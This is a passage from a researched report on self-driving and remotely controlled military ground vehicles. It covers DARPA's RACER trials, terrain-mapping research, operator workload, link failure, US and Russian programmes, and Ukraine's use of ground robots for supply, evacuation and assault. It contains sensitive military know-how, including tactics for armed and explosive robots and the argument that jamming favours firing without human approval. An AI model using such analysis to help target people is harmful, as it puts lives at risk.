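*RoadRunner M&M* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor network that covers 100 metres in every direction instead of 50, takes about 100 ms and was trained on a larger set of drives. On new test routes, its average height error within 50 metres was 40 cm, compared with 74 cm for the earlier network. The share of hazards found at that range rose only from 21 to 27 per cent. In a field test in Pasadena, a vehicle completed a 400-metre course at up to 12 m/s and reached all five waypoints. X-Racer still supplied the detailed map of the nearest 50 metres, so the vehicle did not rely on the new network alone. The researchers left tests over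 tens of kilometres, with a count of human interventions, to future work.

### Delay, sensor range and speed

The speed of the software matters because a vehicle keeps moving while its computer works. The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With a 0.5-second delay before the brakes act, a vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² (losing 4 m/s of speed each second) needs 17.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s. It covers 5 metres during the delay and 12.5 metres while braking. From 20 m/s it needs 60 metres, 10 during the delay and 50 while braking. A braking rate of 4 m/s² is realistic for dirt, since Baxter and colleagues estimated the friction at their Michigan site at 0.4, which would allow about 3.9 m/s² on level ground. The table also shows the effect of RoadRunner's shorter delay, and of ground slippery enough to halve the braking rate.

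| Speed | 0.5 s delay, 4 m/s² | 0.14 s delay, 4 m/s² | 0.5 s delay, 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 17.5 m | 13.9 m | 30 m |
| 15 m/s | 35.6 m | 30.2 m | 63.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 52.8 m | 110 m |

At 20 m/s, faster software shortens the stopping distance by 7 metres, but mud could lengthen it by 50 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at high speed the delay matters less than how far ahead the vehicle can reliably detect a hazard. With the half-second delay and firm ground, a vehicle that detects hazards 25 metres ahead can safely drive at about 12 m/s, and one that detects them 50 metres ahead can drive at about 18 m/s. A more powerful engine does not raise either limit. AlphaTruck's practical top speed is about 10 m/s. Above that, motion smears the sensor data, which makes the position estimates worse, and the sensors' range leaves too little time to react.

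These calculations assume that the vehicle can detect every obstacle in time to stop. A ditch that becomes visible only at 10 metres would require a much lower speed, around 6 or 7 m/s with the half-second delay. A vehicle that always drove that slowly would give up most of its speed on open ground, so its software needs some way to judge when slowing down is worthwhile.

### Slowing down for unseen ground

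A vehicle can drive fast over ground its sensors have measured and slowly into ground they have not. This requires a map that correctly shows which ground is unmeasured, and a common mapping method does not provide one. It marks everything along a laser beam's path as free space until the beam hits something. When a vehicle climbs a hill, beams pass over the top and hit a tall structure beyond, so the map shows the hilltop as clear although no beam has touched it.

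*RAMP* (Sharma, Everett and colleagues, 2022) marks ground as free only near points where lidar has hit it. The map keeps earlier measurements so that ground does not become unknown again every time the robot tilts. The planner rewards quick progress over known ground and penalizes speed over unknown ground. It also rules out slopes that are too steep, sharp turns at speed and turning sideways on a slope, since any of these can tip a robot over.

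The researchers simulated a robot with a top speed of 5 m/s climbing a 30-degree hill with rocks scattered at random on top, out of sight from below. They ran 50 trials of each combination of map and planner. With the common mapping method, a standard planner hit the rocks in 84 per cent of trials, even though it was set to treat unknown space as impassable. With the new map, the standard planner stopped hitting rocks, but it drove slowly, curved up the slope and often slid or tipped over. The full RAMP system reached the goal every time. When the researchers made it even more cautious, its success rate dropped slightly, to 96 per cent. Two real robots later climbed hills with the same software, but these demonstrations did not compare it with alternatives.

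*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the software raises its aversion to risk when the vehicle is moving fast and lowers it when the vehicle is barely making progress. Lowering it keeps a cautious vehicle from getting stuck indefinitely in front of harmless grass. However, accepting more risk when the vehicle is struggling is easier to justify for a light test vehicle in a field than for a heavy one near soldiers.

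### RACER, from 2021 to 2025

In 2021, DARPA began Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), a programme to combine these techniques in software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle without GPS or a route mapped in advance. The software was meant to drive cross-country at least as fast as a human, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a report on a later trial in October 2026. JPL led one of the main teams, so the RoadRunner papers are a rare detailed account of software from the programme.

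The first three experiments took place in California, at Fort Irwin in March 2022, Camp Roberts that September and Fort Irwin again in March 2023. DARPA has published the most figures for the fourth, held in Texas in late 2023, in *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). Two-ton wheeled vehicles with nobody aboard completed more than 30 runs on courses of 3 to 10 miles, among trees, rocks, ditches and creek crossings. They covered over 150 miles (240 km) at speeds of up to 30 mph (about 13 m/s). The teams had never worked at the site or seen sensor data from it, and they had no practice runs. DARPA reported equivalent results at night.

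This is the strongest public evidence for RACER, because the distance was long and the ground was new to the software. However, 30 mph was the top speed, and DARPA gave no average. It also set a goal of fewer human interventions but didn't publish how many there had been, so the vehicle may have driven the 150 miles with almost no help or needed it every mile.

The same experiment introduced the RACER Heavy Platform, a much larger tracked vehicle that weighs 12 tons and is about 6 metres long. It steers by driving its tracks at different speeds, whereas the smaller vehicles turn their front wheels, so it tested whether the software could control very different vehicles. In Texas it drove over 30 miles, but only in a simpler mode that followed a set route while engineers tested its controls and collected data.

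At Fort Hood in October 2025, the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade paired the heavy vehicle with a line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield to clear a lane. Crews who do this job must drive to the edge of the minefield, often under fire. In November, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy in exercises at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said that robots could replace human scouts who now go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. RACER's eighth and final experiment also took place at Fort Irwin.

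DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes all three events and reports that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention, but it gives no speeds, distances or numbers of attempts. A sergeant in the exercise said the system was "working very well for what we need it to". This is encouraging, but it is one user's opinion in an official announcement.

Young also said that retraining the software for a new environment, which used to take weeks, now takes a day. RoadRunner's network did much better on ground it had trained on, so local data could plausibly help a great deal. For the same reason, a network retrained on one day's driving might perform well along that day's routes but badly in the next valley. DARPA has not said how much data the retraining requires or how well the software drove before and after it. A retrained model may also need new safety tests, which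 could take much longer than a day.

### How the claims compare with other tests

Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* presents the programme as proof of navigation without satellites, but the article relies on DARPA's announcement. Researchers outside DARPA have published more detailed tests of similar software, though none of them tested RACER itself. Not all of these researchers are fully independent, since the *TravSUITE* team includes staff of Field AI, a company that grew out of DARPA-funded research at JPL.

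Triest and colleagues tested four versions of self-driving software on a full-size off-road vehicle, using a snowy 1.4 km course with obstacles that included vegetation and traffic cones. A safety operator took over if a collision looked imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The versions needed between one and four interventions each and averaged 4.3 to 5.2 m/s. The version that adjusted its own caution had no collisions and one intervention, while the others had one or two collisions each. With so few events, the ranking of the four could easily be luck, but the results still give a useful indication of overall performance.

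Baxter and colleagues compared a new planner with an older one in 48 real runs on a hilly trail, at 4 to 5.5 m/s. The older planner needed one takeover in 24 runs, when the vehicle slid off its path towards some trees, and the new planner needed none in 24. The vehicle had a three-dimensional map of the site, which a drone had surveyed beforehand, and satellite positioning accurate to about 4 cm. In simulation, both planners often failed at speeds near 10 m/s. Baxter and colleagues state that autonomous vehicles cannot yet operate safely off road at high speed.

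| Test | Distance | Speed | Human takeovers | Earlier knowledge of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, fourth experiment | Over 240 km in more than 30 runs | Up to 13 m/s | Not published | No earlier visits or sensor data |
| Patel and colleagues | 400 m | Up to 12 m/s | No count given; reached all waypoints | Network trained elsewhere |
| Triest and colleagues | 1.4 km per version | 4.3–5.2 m/s on average | 1 to 4 per version | Trained at the same site |
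| Baxter and colleagues | Roughly 125 m per run | 4–5.5 m/s | 1 in 48 runs | Detailed map |

DARPA reports much better performance than the other sources. Some of the difference comes from comparing top speeds with averages, and *TravSUITE*'s vehicle also briefly reached 7.7 m/s. RACER also had more money and more years of testing. Its speed is physically plausible, since a vehicle travelling at 13 m/s with a half-second delay needs about 28 metres to stop on firm ground, which is within the range of its sensors in open country. The outside tests raise doubts about whether such vehicles can go long distances unaided. At the best rate in the snow trial, one intervention per 1.4 km, a 15 km reconnaissance mission would need about 11 interventions. The researchers designed that course to be difficult, so the number on a real mission might be much lower, but DARPA could settle the matter by publishing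 its own intervention rate.

High success rates in other studies often come from easier conditions. *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain* (Majhor and Bos, 2025) reports 98 per cent success in 30,000 simulated trips and no failures in 30 real ones. The real trips used a Clearpath Husky, a small robot that moves at about walking pace. The researchers had first mapped the area by driving the robot around it by remote control, and the robot used satellite positioning accurate to centimetres. Even under those conditions, 30 trips without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

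Vehicles routinely steer around obstacles without satellites by using lidar-inertial odometry. Arriving at the right place after 15 km without them is harder, and DARPA's announcements don't include figures for position error. In the two studies with the best success rates, the vehicles had precise satellite positioning throughout.

### Terrain and weather that still cause failures

Thin and unfamiliar objects are a persistent problem. Lidar can miss wire fences and image recognition easily mislabels them, so a network trained on X-Racer's maps can miss them too. This matters to armies because barbed wire is a common battlefield obstacle. RoadRunner's successor underestimated the danger of small Joshua trees in the Mojave Desert, which were absent from its training data, and treated an overhead bridge as high, risky ground. In the snow trial, one version planned a path through traffic cones.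 These are all cases of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the conditions in use.

Moving objects also cause problems, because RoadRunner's labeling method assumes that the scene stays still for a minute. When another vehicle followed the test car, the hindsight map showed hazards on an empty road. The network handled that case, but a battlefield has many more moving vehicles and people than a ranch in California.

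Hidden ground can also trap a vehicle without damaging it. In the snow trial, one version sent the vehicle into vegetation outside the camera's view because the goal lay directly behind it, and the vehicle got stuck in a dead end. Software that plans only within a 100-metre map can repeatedly get a vehicle stuck this way. A remote operator can back the vehicle out if the link works.

The published evidence is thinnest on weather. The snow trial took place on one course, and DARPA reported successful creek crossings and night driving. None of these tests measured how performance changes in heavy rain, thick fog, deep mud or the dust of a vehicle ahead. Filters can remove some dust from lidar data, but they cannot recover the ground behind a dense cloud. Slowing down is the sensible response, though it carries other risks under fire.

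Sunlight and heat can cause failures even on a clear day. On AlphaTruck, direct sun washed out the camera images, and high temperatures slowed the computer until navigation failed. On one outing, heat also shut down the network router, which cut the communication link. Larger vehicles can carry cooled enclosures, but these have more heat to remove. According to Rana and colleagues, the computers in a full-size research vehicle can draw about 7 kilowatts.

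According to a photo caption in *RACER* (Sakell, 2026), the programme's vehicles can drive at speeds "only limited by considerations of sensor performance, mechanical constraints, and safety". In fog, deep mud or tall grass, those limits may make the vehicles slower than a human driver.

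## How well do vehicles with nobody aboard work in trials and in war?

When driving software gets stuck in a dead end, someone has to steer the vehicle out over a data link. An army short of soldiers gains much less from uncrewed vehicles if each one needs one or two full-time operators.

### How many vehicles can one person run?

Remote operation does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), but the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot. An operator replaces the driver, and an armed vehicle may need a second operator for its weapon. A ground robot's camera sits so low that a reconnaissance drone overhead gives a much better view, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) explains. Other soldiers load cargo, charge batteries, repair damage and keep the communications running.

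To save people as well as protect them, an army needs one operator to look after several vehicles. In the early 2000s, researchers on human-robot interaction, including Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, developed a simple estimate of how many, known as fan-out:

vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can do useful work without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand its situation and give it new instructions. If a vehicle drives by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the operator can help three others in that time, so fan-out is 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4. In a firefight, the same vehicle might need attention after only 10 seconds. Fan-out then falls to 10 ÷ 30 + 1, or about 1.3, and one person can barely manage one vehicle.

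Even four is an upper limit, because it leaves the operator no rest and assumes that the vehicles need help one at a time. If each of the four needs help a quarter of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time, and at least one will have to wait, perhaps in view of the enemy. These overlaps can be more common in combat, since an ambush can create problems for every vehicle at once.

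Better driving software raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time. The best version in the snow trial by Triest and colleagues needed one intervention in 1.4 km, or nearly five minutes of driving at 5 m/s. If each intervention took a minute, one person could in theory supervise five of these vehicles while they drive. But better driving software does not shorten the time a person needs to judge whether someone is hostile.

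Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an analysis by retired US Army leaders Dave Rowland and Brian Hester. A brigade cannot expand its use of uncrewed vehicles if each one needs a soldier's continuous control. Rowland and Hester expect soldiers to move from operating single vehicles to supervising several, and eventually to commanding autonomous formations. The fan-out formula suggests this shift will come sooner for supply convoys than for assaults.

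### What a vehicle does when the link fails

All these estimates assume that the operator can communicate with the vehicle. Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти* ("Robots instead of infantry"), describes the weaknesses of each type of link used in Ukraine. Russian jamming can disrupt radio and satellite connections. SpaceX, the American owner of the Starlink satellite internet service, can also limit its bandwidth. Jamming cannot affect an optical fibre that unwinds behind the robot, but the fibre often catches on trees and stones and breaks. Ukrainian units therefore put several control systems on each robot.

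Longer routes have made the problem worse. According to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, while supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 km or more. At 15 km/h, near the top of their usual speed, a 20 km trip takes 80 minutes each way, so the link has to last nearly three hours for the robot to deliver its load and return. Since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated equipment to jam Starlink's frequencies, and even without jamming, the service often cannot carry continuous video from a combat robot.

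Designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle should do when the link fails. The simplest choice is to stop. A stationary vehicle will not run anyone over, and the link may come back, as the designers of the Soviet teletank hoped. But Bidochko notes that in Ukraine a broken video link can leave a robot stranded in a crater or on an exposed road. There it is an easy target and may block the next robot's route.

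Alternatively, the vehicle can turn back. Retracing its path may take it out of the jammed area within a few hundred metres, over ground its sensors have already covered. To do this, it must determine its position, often without GPS. A drone watching the vehicle may also follow it back to its operators.

If the vehicle continues, it can still finish a supply run or get a wounded soldier to safety. This requires the most autonomy, because the software must handle anything the operator would have, such as a new crater or a person lying on the track. The best choice depends on the load and how far the vehicle has travelled. The case for continuing is much stronger when the vehicle is carrying a casualty than when it is carrying water.

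Weapons and driving need separate rules for a lost link. If a human must approve firing, the gun cannot fire after the link fails, even if the vehicle keeps driving. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore stop an armed robot from firing without hitting it. This gives armies a military reason to let software fire without human approval, even if their current policies strongly favour requiring it.

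### The US Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army intended its Robotic Combat Vehicle to scout and fight ahead of crewed vehicles. In the first trial with soldiers, at Fort Carson in summer 2020, old M113 armoured carriers converted to remote control stood in for the robots. A platoon controlled them from modified Bradleys, the same vehicles the Army used to test two-person crews. Each Bradley had its own driver and gunner, while four soldiers in the back operated two robots, a fan-out (robots per operator) of one half.

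Most public information about the crews' experience comes from officials. Brigadier General Coffman reported that the Bradleys' two-person crews were not overwhelmed, but other soldiers were handling the robots. The U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* quotes a more cautious comment from Coffman, who predicted that robots would go into the most dangerous places in the future but added, "We're not there 100% yet." The second trial, which was planned to involve three platoons of robots with their control vehicles, took place at Fort Hood in summer 2022, some months later than planned, with purpose-built light and medium prototypes. The Army arranged for a third party to assess the crews and vehicles and for senior leaders to receive the findings.

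The Army cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2025. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* gives the price as $3 million per vehicle, and Bidochko attributes the programme's trouble to cost or survivability. Those two problems are hard to separate because a vehicle that is not tough enough to survive must be cheap enough to lose, and an explosive drone costing under $1,000 can disable one that is neither. Axe puts the price of some Ukrainian ground robots at a few tens of thousands of dollars. An army could buy 100 robots at $30,000 each for the price of one Robotic Combat Vehicle. They would not do the same job, but their lower price helps explain why American interest in ground robots continued after the cancellation.

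In 2026 the Army gave priority to narrower tasks. In July it chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields and other obstacles under fire while their operators stay out of sight of the breach. It plans to assess a unit with this equipment in early 2027. On October 1 it ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command to bring such machines into its formations. Another new office, Mission Autonomy, is meant to combine existing systems into packages for combat engineering, fire support and logistics, including resupply and casualty evacuation. According to Bidochko, someone with years of experience in Army robotics asked at the office's launch in Detroit whether this was just another reset.

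Breaching is a sensible first task for vehicles with nobody aboard. The location of the obstacle is usually known, the task has a clear end, and the crews who do it now face extreme danger. The choice also reflects experience in Ukraine. A June 2025 US Army assessment of a robot-only assault there recommended robotic breaching tools for engineer units.

The Army is still studying armed formations. In an Army Research Laboratory study reported by Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared supply of small drones. They fought an enemy force controlled by people. The soldiers adapted quickly, and they rated their workload as stable even as the missions became more complex. This is better evidence than a general's impression, because the enemy could react and the researchers measured workload.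 However, people can feel comfortable while missing things, and the study provides little evidence that robots save personnel, since 13 soldiers ran a formation with only two ground robots.

### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

On October 15, 2026, DARPA tested a more autonomous team at Fort Knox, Kentucky, with four vehicles that used RACER's driving software. In OKDIARIO's account, the operator received a simulated warning, based on satellite images, of where a threat might be, and sent the team there by marking a grid square on passable ground. The lead vehicle drove up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped to wait for orders. Two others moved forward to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away, and the last vehicle advanced.

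The software handled driving, detection and tracking. For each detection, it sent the operator a cropped image from the vehicle's sensors, and the operator had to approve any shot. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, described the rule in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*: "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." This arrangement is known as having a human in the loop, although the software chose what the operator saw.

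The trial shows that one team of vehicles can carry out the whole sequence, from a tip to a simulated shot, with nobody steering. That is an advance on the 2020 trial, in which each robot needed two operators. The bottleneck is now human review. The lead vehicle could drive itself for as long as the ground allowed, but it had to stop and wait once it found something. In a fight with many detections, the time a person needs to examine each image would limit how many vehicles that person could supervise.

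Neither the Army nor DARPA published the number of correct detections, misses or false alerts, or how long operators took to respond. Operators watched the vehicles from a control room, but outsiders can't calculate how many vehicles each one handled without knowing how many operators there were. The enemy was simulated, and the audience was invited. US European Command had requested the trial because it wanted to send robots beyond its own front line, where jamming was likely. DARPA planned another trial for December to collect soldiers' opinions.

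### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia had already tested a large armed robot, the Uran-9, in the war in Syria in 2018. The tracked vehicle carries a cannon and anti-tank missiles. In June that year a specialist from a research institute of the Russian defence ministry described the results at a conference, and Russian and foreign media reported the talk. Operators had lost control of the vehicle for up to a minute on 17 occasions, and for up to an hour and a half on two more. They could control it reliably only from a few hundred metres away, not the expected few kilometres. The vehicle also had trouble with its running gear and could not fire properly on the move.

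An army has little reason to invent such faults in its own equipment, so this account is more credible than most claims about military robots. The figures omit total operating hours, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Even so, losing control of a vehicle for 90 minutes in battle is almost as bad as losing the vehicle. The short control range also forced operators to stay near the fighting, much as teletank crews had in 1940.

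The specialist concluded that ground robots would not be ready for conventional combat for another 10 to 15 years. Russia accepted the Uran-9 into service in early 2019 anyway. Since then, the ground robots used in war have mainly been much smaller and cheaper.

### Supply and evacuation in Ukraine

Ukrainian units turned to ground robots because small explosive drones had made driving near the front deadly. Trucks can still reach depots in the rear, but for the last few kilometres soldiers used to move supplies in pickups, then on motorcycles or quad bikes, and finally on foot. A robot can make that journey without exposing a driver.

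Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives 31,398 for October, or roughly one every 85 seconds. Bidochko adds that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Missions per unit changed little over those months, from about 64 to 61, so the early growth came from more units using robots.

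These figures come from one side in the war. They count only successful missions, so they cannot show how often robots fail. Units log the missions in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points that they can exchange for equipment. This gives them a reason to record every success, and perhaps to split one delivery into two. A separate system called ePoints verifies completed missions, which should limit made-up entries.

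Most of the missions are not combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, a leading user of ground robots, about 95 per cent of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. If 2 per cent held across the army, October's total would include around 630 combat missions. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* attributes the more than 9,000 missions in March to robots carrying weapons or explosives, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the ministry counted 9,072 missions of every kind that month.

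The same brigade reports that its robots were delivering 300 tons a month by January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier, and that they now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In March, near Pokrovsk, commanders sent a robot about 12 km each way to collect a wounded soldier because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. During the 12-hour trip, a drone hit the robot and the operators briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived.

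The overall effect on casualties is less certain. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* cites the Ukrainian General Staff as saying that robots have reduced personnel casualties by up to 30 per cent. Bidochko traces that number to a 2024 model of what systematic use could achieve in the units that robots support, so it is a forecast rather than a measured result. Still, robots have almost certainly spared many soldiers dangerous journeys, since each successful delivery replaces at least part of a trip that people would otherwise make.

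Sources disagree about how well the fleet works as a whole. Bidochko says common standards have let more than 200 manufacturers supply what increasingly functions as a single fleet. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) counts about 550 models from 270 manufacturers and quotes a Ukrainian officer, Ivan Halenko, who complains that the robots have different motors, connectors, nuts and bolts. Both descriptions can be true, because shared software can help a commander plan missions for all the robots even when a mechanic lacks the right part to repair one.

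### How many robots are lost?

Losses appear to be very high, though no public source gives a reliable rate for the whole front. In late 2025 the head of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. A Ukrainian officer estimated that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. In one rescue, Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days.

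Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours, but that figure combines robots destroyed by the enemy with ones whose batteries run out. Ukraine ordered 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026 and logged about 66,000 successful missions, fewer than three for each robot ordered. Some of those robots had probably not arrived or were still in storage, so this ratio is not an average lifespan, but it fits the other signs that units use up robots quickly.

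Enemy drones and mines cause many losses, and ordinary breakdowns cause others. In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, a commander in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion describes mud-clogged wheels, failed electronics and robots that do not survive their first battle. More armour would help against some weapons but add weight, heat and cost. Ukraine has mostly accepted heavier losses in return for robots that are mobile and easy to replace.

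Russia also uses ground robots, mainly small carriers such as the Kurier. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented Russian models, at least 20 of them with confirmed combat use, but judges Russia's effort far smaller than Ukraine's. Ukrainian forces have destroyed both supply and combat versions near Vovchansk, according to a Ukrainian servicewoman in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine built the ground drone playbook. Russia copied it*.

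Ukraine's figures for Russian ground robot losses conflict. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone units had struck more than 3,000 of the robots in 2026 by mid-September, including over 500 destroyed or knocked out in August. The claimed total passed 4,000 in November, but the General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213, according to *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026). The larger number may include robots that drones hit more than once or only damaged. Russia is losing many robots, but the figures are too inconsistent to compare its loss rate with Ukraine's.

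### Attacks without infantry

Combat missions are a small share of all missions by uncrewed vehicles but attract most of the attention. Reports of the best-known cases all come originally from the armies involved.

| Action | Who reported it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack near Lyptsi with ground robots and drones, late 2024 | Ukrainian brigade | Destroyed Russian positions |
| Assault in the Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | Ukrainian brigade, with video | Two soldiers surrendered |
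| Robot with a machine gun at a front-line position, late 2025 | Ukrainian army corps | Held the position for 45 days |
| Landing of an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, July 2026 | Ukrainian brigade | Fired on targets ashore |
| Assault by 28 robots, late October 2026 | Russian military channels, with video | Russian drones stopped it |

The attack near Lyptsi was the first in which Ukraine used ground robots and drones in place of infantry, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones*. The brigade said it used dozens of machines, some to fire machine guns and others to lay or clear mines. The spokesman who confirmed the attack did not give its date.

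Before the surrender, infantry from the 3rd Assault Brigade had twice attacked a Russian position and failed, with deaths, according to the brigade's statement in The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*. The brigade then sent four ground robots carrying explosives. One blew up the entrance, and a second drove up to the bunker and stopped. The soldiers inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender and held it up. They then walked to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner.

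The brigade calls this the first time a robotic assault took prisoners without infantry. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, in *'Robots don't bleed'*, describe the claim as hard to corroborate. The video is good evidence that the surrender happened, but cannot show that it was the first. The second robot's operator held it back from exploding, and someone watching could read the cardboard and recognize a surrender, after which the law protects a soldier from attack. The event therefore does not show whether software could have done the same.

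The unit behind this attack, a company named NC13, said in April 2026 that it had carried out more than 100 robot attacks. It sends five or six explosive robots at a time, along with others that carry guns. It reports that Russian soldiers have sometimes abandoned positions because they thought infantry was coming. There is no independent count of how many of the attacks succeeded.

The robot that held a position for 45 days was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. It fired at the request of command and observation posts, so soldiers elsewhere did at least part of the watching. This deployment was probably exceptional, since other reports say armed robots last days or less, and the army corps had reason to publicize its best result. Still,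 it suggests that a remotely controlled gun can block an approach for weeks if the enemy fails to destroy it and someone can keep servicing it.

The largest reported robot attack failed, according to Russian channels, which published video of drones hitting Ukrainian robots near Lyman and said that 28 robots had taken part, 20 with grenade launchers and eight with explosives. Defence24 dates the attack to October 28 and had found no confirmation from the Ukrainian command by November 6. Axe places it near the village of Druzheliubivka, on or shortly before October 30, and calls it the largest confirmed robot attack of the war. "Confirmed" seems too strong, because both the number and the outcome come from the Russian side.

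The Russians apparently spotted the robots from far away and sent drones against them. The video leaves it unclear whether any robot came close enough to attack. Axe responds that the robots are cheap and that the next 28 might get through. That is possible, but sending more robots would not be enough by itself if slow vehicles must cross open ground in daylight while drones watch. The same Ukrainian corps had better results earlier in 2026 in an operation called Vivaldi. Heavy drones flew armed robots over the front and set them down near or behind Russian positions, and jamming limited Russian drones during the advance. The corps says it regained 277 square kilometres, but the operation also used many other forces, so the robots' contribution is unknown.

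### What remote control achieved and what autonomy did

Ukraine achieved nearly all its results with remotely controlled vehicles. According to Bidochko, most systems that manufacturers call autonomous follow a set route or avoid simple obstacles, while people make the important decisions. Each additional machine generally needs another operator. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. This is one executive's guess, but Rowland and Hester also describe most Ukrainian ground robots as remotely operated or only slightly autonomous.

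Software has helped somewhat with aiming. The robot in the 45-day deployment has software to track and recognize targets, and the one that landed on Kinburn Spit had an AI-assisted targeting system. Operators controlled both robots. Public accounts don't show how often the software found a target its operator had missed, or marked something harmless. Mykola Zinkevych, the officer who commanded the assault that ended in surrender, opposes letting a machine decide to fire, and asks how anyone could be sure it would tell friend from foe.

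The war in Ukraine therefore provides strong evidence that replacing a driver with a distant operator can save lives, but weak evidence about self-driving vehicles in combat. The best evidence on self-driving comes from American trials, where nobody was shooting and few if any opponents tried to cut the link. A vehicle that crosses 15 km of desert by itself may still fail among craters and drones. Ukraine's success also relied on thousands of operators, so it does not show that a small number of supervisors could do the same work.

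Ukraine's experience shows where autonomy would help most. Bidochko lists automatic switching between communication channels, navigation without GPS, and automation of routine work such as routing and loading. Each of these would let a vehicle work longer without an operator's attention or reduce the harm from a lost link, and none requires software to choose a target.

### Can robots hold ground without infantry?

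Many analysts doubt that robots can replace foot soldiers. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, and compares using them alone to using tanks without infantry. Kirichenko argues that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to clear the buildings and stay there. A robot cannot easily climb stairs, search a cellar or move a wounded comrade onto a stretcher. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, also thinks current technology cannot replace people on a large scale.

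*Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) also finds that ground robots are currently best suited to support, engineering, reconnaissance, supply and evacuation. It describes direct combat as promising but limited by control links, jamming, mobility, endurance and operator workload.

Supporters reply that robots can be worth using without replacing all infantry. The Strategist's *Better to use and lose robots than soldiers* presents them as a way for a country with fewer soldiers to substitute machines for people, and argues that the remaining challenge is to expand their use. Zinkevych's goal for 2026 was to replace only a third of the infantry with drones and robots. The 45-day deployment is their best example, because no soldiers were in a position that would have put several at risk.

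Much of the disagreement depends on what "holding" means. A remotely controlled machine gun can stop an enemy from crossing a field as long as its control link works and it has ammunition. Occupying a village also means searching houses, guarding prisoners and dealing with civilians, and no published case shows robots doing that alone. For now the critics are right about towns and trenches, but the supporters have a good case for open approaches that a few guns can cover. Even there, the robot needs regular maintenance, and if it cannot drive back, a soldier has to go forward with batteries and ammunition.

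## How does a machine rank threats and recommend a weapon?

In the Fort Knox trial, a vehicle that found a possible target had to wait until an operator examined the picture. Software that sorts the detections and suggests a weapon could shorten that wait. It could also help a crew of two or three, with fewer people to search for targets and aim. The best-documented system of this kind is ATLAS, a US Army prototype.

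ATLAS stands for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System, although in early 2019 the Army still used "Automated" instead of "Aided". That year, a headline about "AI-powered killing machines" prompted the Army to revise its notice to companies to put more emphasis on human control, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019).

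### ATLAS from sensor to trigger

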